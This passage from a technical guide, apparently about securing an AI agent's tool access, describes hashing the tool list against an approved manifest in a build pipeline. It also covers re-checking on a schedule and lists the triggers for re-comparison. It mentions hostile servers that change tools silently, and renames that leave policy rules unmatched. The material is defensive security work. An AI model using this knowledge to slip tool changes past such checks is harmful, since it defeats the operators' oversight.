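### Checks in the build pipeline

A build pipeline is the automated sequence that tests and packages software before release. The retailer can store its approved manifest beside its policy and add a check to the pipeline:

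1. Fetch the current tool list with the agent's own credentials.
2. Put it in a standard form, with a fixed order and consistent spacing, and compute its hash.
3. Compare the hash with that of the approved manifest.
4. If they differ, stop the build until a reviewer has approved both the new manifest and the policy.
5. Run the policy tests, including the forbidden calls.

Step 2 prevents false alarms. The original program removed extra spaces before hashing. When Bharti compared hashes without doing the same, 34 of 781 entries wrongly appeared out of date.

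This check would have caught the rename that left rule 5 without a tool to match. The hash would have changed, and the build would have stopped until a reviewer compared the rules with the new list.

Existing scanners can do part of the re-checking. Agent Audit, from Zhang and colleagues, has a rule that detects drift from a saved baseline, and it can fail a build over findings above a chosen severity. Snyk's Agent Scan can run in a pipeline too, but only with an option that starts every server without asking for consent, so it should run in a disposable container without live credentials.

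A remote server can change between builds, so the retailer should also compare the lists on a schedule, perhaps every night. Having the enforcement point refuse any tool whose current definition doesn't match the manifest is safer still. The protocol's change notifications can prompt an earlier check, but a hostile server might not send them.

### When to compare again

Most changes require only part of the comparison.

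| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A tool is new or has a new name, description or schema | Its inventory entry, the rule matching and its edges in the flow graph |
| A server has a new version, owner or address | Its inventory entry and the fixed test calls |
| A rule, default or mode changes | The set of permitted actions and the policy tests |
| An account or key gains access | The routes to each important outcome |
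| Someone new can write to an input | The flow graph and the ranking |
| The agent takes on or drops a task | The list of surplus permissions |
| The model or agent software changes | The policy record and the tests with the model |
| An incident or an unexplained blocked call occurs | The confirmation test for that outcome |
| A fixed period passes, such as three months | The whole comparison |

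When a Cedar policy changes, Cedar Analysis can report whether the new version permits more than the old one, which helps the reviewer decide how much to retest. Re-checking at a fixed interval covers changes the other triggers miss, such as a key someone copied to the script server by hand.
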